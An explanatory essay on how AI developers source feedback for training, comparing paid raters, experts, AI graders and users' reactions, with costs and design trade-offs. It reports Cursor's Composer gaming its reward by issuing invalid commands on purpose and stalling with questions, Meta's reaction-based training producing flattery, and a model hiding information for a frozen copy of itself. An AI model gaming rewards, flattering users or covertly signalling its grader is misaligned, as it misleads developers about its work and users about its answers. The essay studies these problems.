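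Developers also pay the companies that recruit these people. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build large AI models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a report by The Information for these figures and adds that about two thirds of the revenue goes to contractors. A client therefore pays roughly $1.50 for each dollar of wages. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to Forbes figures in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. These totals include other services, such as simulated software for agents to practise in, so they don't show what developers spend on ratings alone.

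Some of this money pays for standards that a developer can reuse. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer, Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, but an AI grader can apply each list repeatedly. If an expert earning $90 an hour spends three hours on a list and the grader uses it on 1,000 replies, the expert's work costs 27 cents per reply.

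Users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, but people rarely give explicit ones. Meta's researchers report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from the company's assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Users' behaviour provides far more data. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion shown. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

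| Source of judgement | Cost | Supply | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General paid raters | About $4–5 in wages per 15-minute task | Batches ordered in advance | Usually an outsider | Little time or expertise |
| Hired experts | Often $90 an hour, up to $400 | About 30,000 people a week at Mercor | Usually an outsider | Scarce and expensive |
| AI graders | Computing time | As much as the developer pays for | A model | Consistent biases |
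| Users' thumbs and emoji | Almost nothing | A small share of replies | The user | Reward for pleasing people |
| Traces of use | Almost nothing | Hundreds of millions of requests a day at Cursor | The user, through behaviour | Unclear meaning |

Speed may attract developers to users' reactions more than price does, because judgements are most useful when they are about the current model's replies. Lambert describes a typical contract for paid comparisons as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the first weeks spent on calibration. A small contract costs about $500,000. By contrast, Cursor can release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

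### What companies gained from users' reactions

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, partly to learn from its users. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) argued that data from paid crowdworkers "does not ultimately scale in size" and may not reflect users' interests.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on feedback from users and from crowdworkers. A model trained on 94,428 free thumbs ratings from users classified messages as good or bad with 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on about a quarter as many paid crowdworker labels (22,928) reached 88.8%. Combining the two sources, after removing unreliable users, raised accuracy only to 89.2%. But the test counted crowdworkers' verdicts as correct, which favoured the model trained on their labels, so it can't show whose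 judgement was better.

About 30% of participants also held adversarial or toxic conversations, according to the researchers' automatic classification. Users flagged some messages as inappropriate, but crowdworkers considered 46% of those messages good. Removing users whose ratings too often disagreed with a model's predictions improved accuracy only slightly, and it might also exclude honest people with unusual tastes. The finished chatbot, trained using both sources, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%.

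*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a reward model on labels derived from users' behaviour instead of their ratings. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and the reward model rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

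*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that training on signals based on conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, while signals based on users' sentiment or reactions reduced such messages.

Meta's experiment with Love reactions shows how the benefits and drawbacks change as users' opinions are given more weight. The researchers weighted annotators' judgements of helpfulness at 0.7 and their judgements of safety at 0.3, then added a third reward for predicted Love reactions.

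| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, because people often give a heart as they end a chat. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, which users rarely react to with a heart. Training scored single replies to recorded prompts, so it encouraged a warm tone but did not reward replies for affection they might earn later.

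### Accepted code

Cursor's users judge a model they work with all day, but their reactions depend mostly on whether its code is useful. In a simplified version of the Tab reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns more reward by suggesting nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training with a more complex reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28% in relative terms.

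The company later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the trained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also found two ways to game the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

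Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming feedback is harder when the judges are real people trying to get something done. This is plausible for broken code, which programmers notice, but less so for flattery, which people may enjoy. Trust could also distort coding data, since programmers who trust the assistant may accept suggestions without reading them. The number of suggestions that stay in the project is harder to inflate than the number accepted.

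### Why a Meta team kept outside raters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team relied mainly on paid annotators rather than users' reactions, even though the characters were meant for social conversation and the company had millions of users. Some annotators read conversations and ranked possible replies by how engaging they were, and others chatted with the characters.

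The team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the reward model preferred wordy answers to useful questions.
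- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and pleasantries are common, so the reward model favoured flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the reward model could recognise the activity instead of assessing the reply.
- The reward model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, and too little to the reply it was scoring.

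The last problem is evidence from a real product that satisfaction from earlier in a conversation can distort a reward model trained on single ratings. It doesn't show that the characters created this satisfaction by charming anyone, since a useful earlier answer would have the same effect.

The team still used the predictions to help choose example replies for fine-tuning, so users' reactions had some influence on the weights. Users also judged the finished models in week-long tests, where seven of eight new versions increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in use per user.

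Outside raters therefore didn't stop Meta from optimising for engagement, because Meta asked them to judge engagement. They prevented a character from increasing its main reward by winning over a particular user, but Meta could still choose the versions that kept people talking.

### What permission to train on chats allows

The consumer settings that let OpenAI and Anthropic train on chats could cover very different uses. A company can take only the prompts and pay outsiders to judge new replies, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It can also pay outsiders to grade the recorded replies, or it can train on users' reactions, which makes the users the judges.

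Katya's second job at Mercor was of the middle kind. She graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. The criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

A user who agrees to "training" may not know which of these uses a company has in mind. OpenAI excludes business data by default, which may also skew what it learns from its users. People who chat for companionship are more likely to be individual users than business users, so their reactions may be overrepresented.

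### Pressures towards users as judges

A chat company's business depends on satisfying users, so it has a commercial reason to measure their satisfaction directly. The Love experiment used heart reactions partly because they were linked to people coming back. Each ten-point rise in the share of hearts among a new user's reactions went with 8% higher odds that the person would still be active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Advertising adds to the incentive to keep users, and some companion apps already earn more from it when people stay longer.

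Personalisation adds to this pressure. An outsider can judge whether an explanation of a tax rule is correct, but not whether it suits how a particular person likes to learn. Each user can judge this immediately, whereas paying someone to study every user would be far too expensive.

Other kinds of work are better suited to outside judges, or to no human judge at all. Developers pay lawyers and doctors because most users can't tell whether legal or medical advice is right. For office work, companies are building practice environments where a program can check the result. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor bought a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.

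Bad publicity and legal risk also discourage companies from relying on users' approval, but so far they have limited the practice without ending it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reduced the influence of user feedback but kept using it. If the eight states' lawsuits citing sycophancy succeed, they could make such training more expensive. Laws on companion chatbots have a less direct effect. California's SB 243, for example, covers matters such as disclosing that the chatbot is an AI and responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't regulate whose approval a developer may use as a reward.

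These pressures apply to different parts of a model's behaviour. Outside judgement and automatic checks are likely to remain dominant in law, medicine, mathematics and office work, where mistakes can be serious and users can't always spot them. Programmers' reactions are already shaping coding models, but they depend on the quality of the code, which limits how much a relationship with the model can affect them. Users are most likely to become the judges of tone, personality and companionship, because there is no correct answer to check, experts have no obvious advantage, and the user's feelings are part of the product. Unfortunately, these are also the areas where a relationship with the user can most improve a model's ratings.

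### Does an AI grader count as an outsider?

An AI grader hasn't taken part in the conversation. While its weights stay fixed, as they did for InstructGPT's reward model, repeated exposure to the chat model's charm can't make its grading more favorable.

But a grader that isn't a user can still apply users' standards. Meta trained a model to predict Love reactions, and across ten versions of the chat model, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. Training against such a grader indirectly makes users the judges. A grader that applies an expert's criteria passes on the expert's standards instead, along with the grader's own biases.

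A grader retrained on ratings from people who have grown fond of the current model may also favour that model's style, much as Anthropic's weekly updates could have reinforced its workers' tastes.

Siro and colleagues found that a user's follow-up message can also sway an AI grader. Notes saying that the user loves reassurance might do the same. A grader closely related to the chat model is another risk, because in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model learned to pass hidden information to a frozen copy of itself. An AI grader is a good substitute for an outside rater only if its standards come from people outside the conversation and the transcript it grades doesn't include the user's verdict.

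### Using users' data while keeping the judge apart

The most direct design has outsiders judge replies to real users' prompts. Like InstructGPT's contractors, Meta's annotators didn't see the user's next message, so it couldn't sway them. At GlobalLogic's wages and Mercor's margin, 100,000 such judgements would cost roughly $600,000 to $800,000. Strangers would also have to read private conversations, after the company had removed identifying details.

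This design keeps much of the benefit of fresh data. Nie and colleagues trained one version of their model on prompts from conversations with the latest model and another on prompts from conversations with earlier models. The fresh prompts increased the amount of engagement by 10.6% and its regularity by 1.6%. Users had supplied these prompts, but other people could judge the responses. Annotators who only read the conversations also made more predictable choices, though not necessarily more correct ones. Meta's final reward model predicted their choices 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.0% for annotators who chatted with the characters.

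A cheaper version lets users point out problems and pays outsiders to judge them. A thumbs-down would send the conversation to a rater but would not directly affect the reward. This concentrates the raters' time on likely failures, but a user who is fond of the assistant may not report its mistakes. The developer would therefore also need to check a random sample of conversations.

Users can also explain what went wrong instead of giving a grade. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Meta's researchers had a model rewrite replies using what users said in their follow-up messages. In a second method, a separate reward model scored 64 candidate replies to each prompt. For mathematics, simulated users said where a mistake was without giving the correct answer. A complaint like this is useful because someone else can check it, but a request for more praise is harder to deal with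 because following it makes the reply more flattering.

Side-by-side choices keep the user as the judge, but goodwill that would raise both scores equally no longer affects the result. This format suits products where people already want to see alternatives. Lambert notes that the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request and trains on which one the user selects. In a chat, asking users to choose interrupts them, and an attached user may still prefer the more affectionate reply.

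Asking for a rating later gives people time to discover mistakes. In a simple model, a rating given at once is

apparent quality + mood + attachment

and a rating given a week later is

actual quality + attachment

The delay removes the influence of a passing mood and the reward for sounding right when wrong, but the user's attachment remains and may even have grown. The developer also gets fewer answers and has to work out which reply deserves the credit. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar trade-off as coding tasks get longer, with feedback coming less often but being clearer because the user will be judging a complete result.

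The wording of the delayed question can reduce the effect of attachment. A user's fondness for the assistant is less likely to affect their answer to "Did the hotel have your booking?" than to "How satisfied are you with your assistant?" But this only works when the user can report a definite outcome, and someone who wanted comfort or company may have nothing to report except how they feel.
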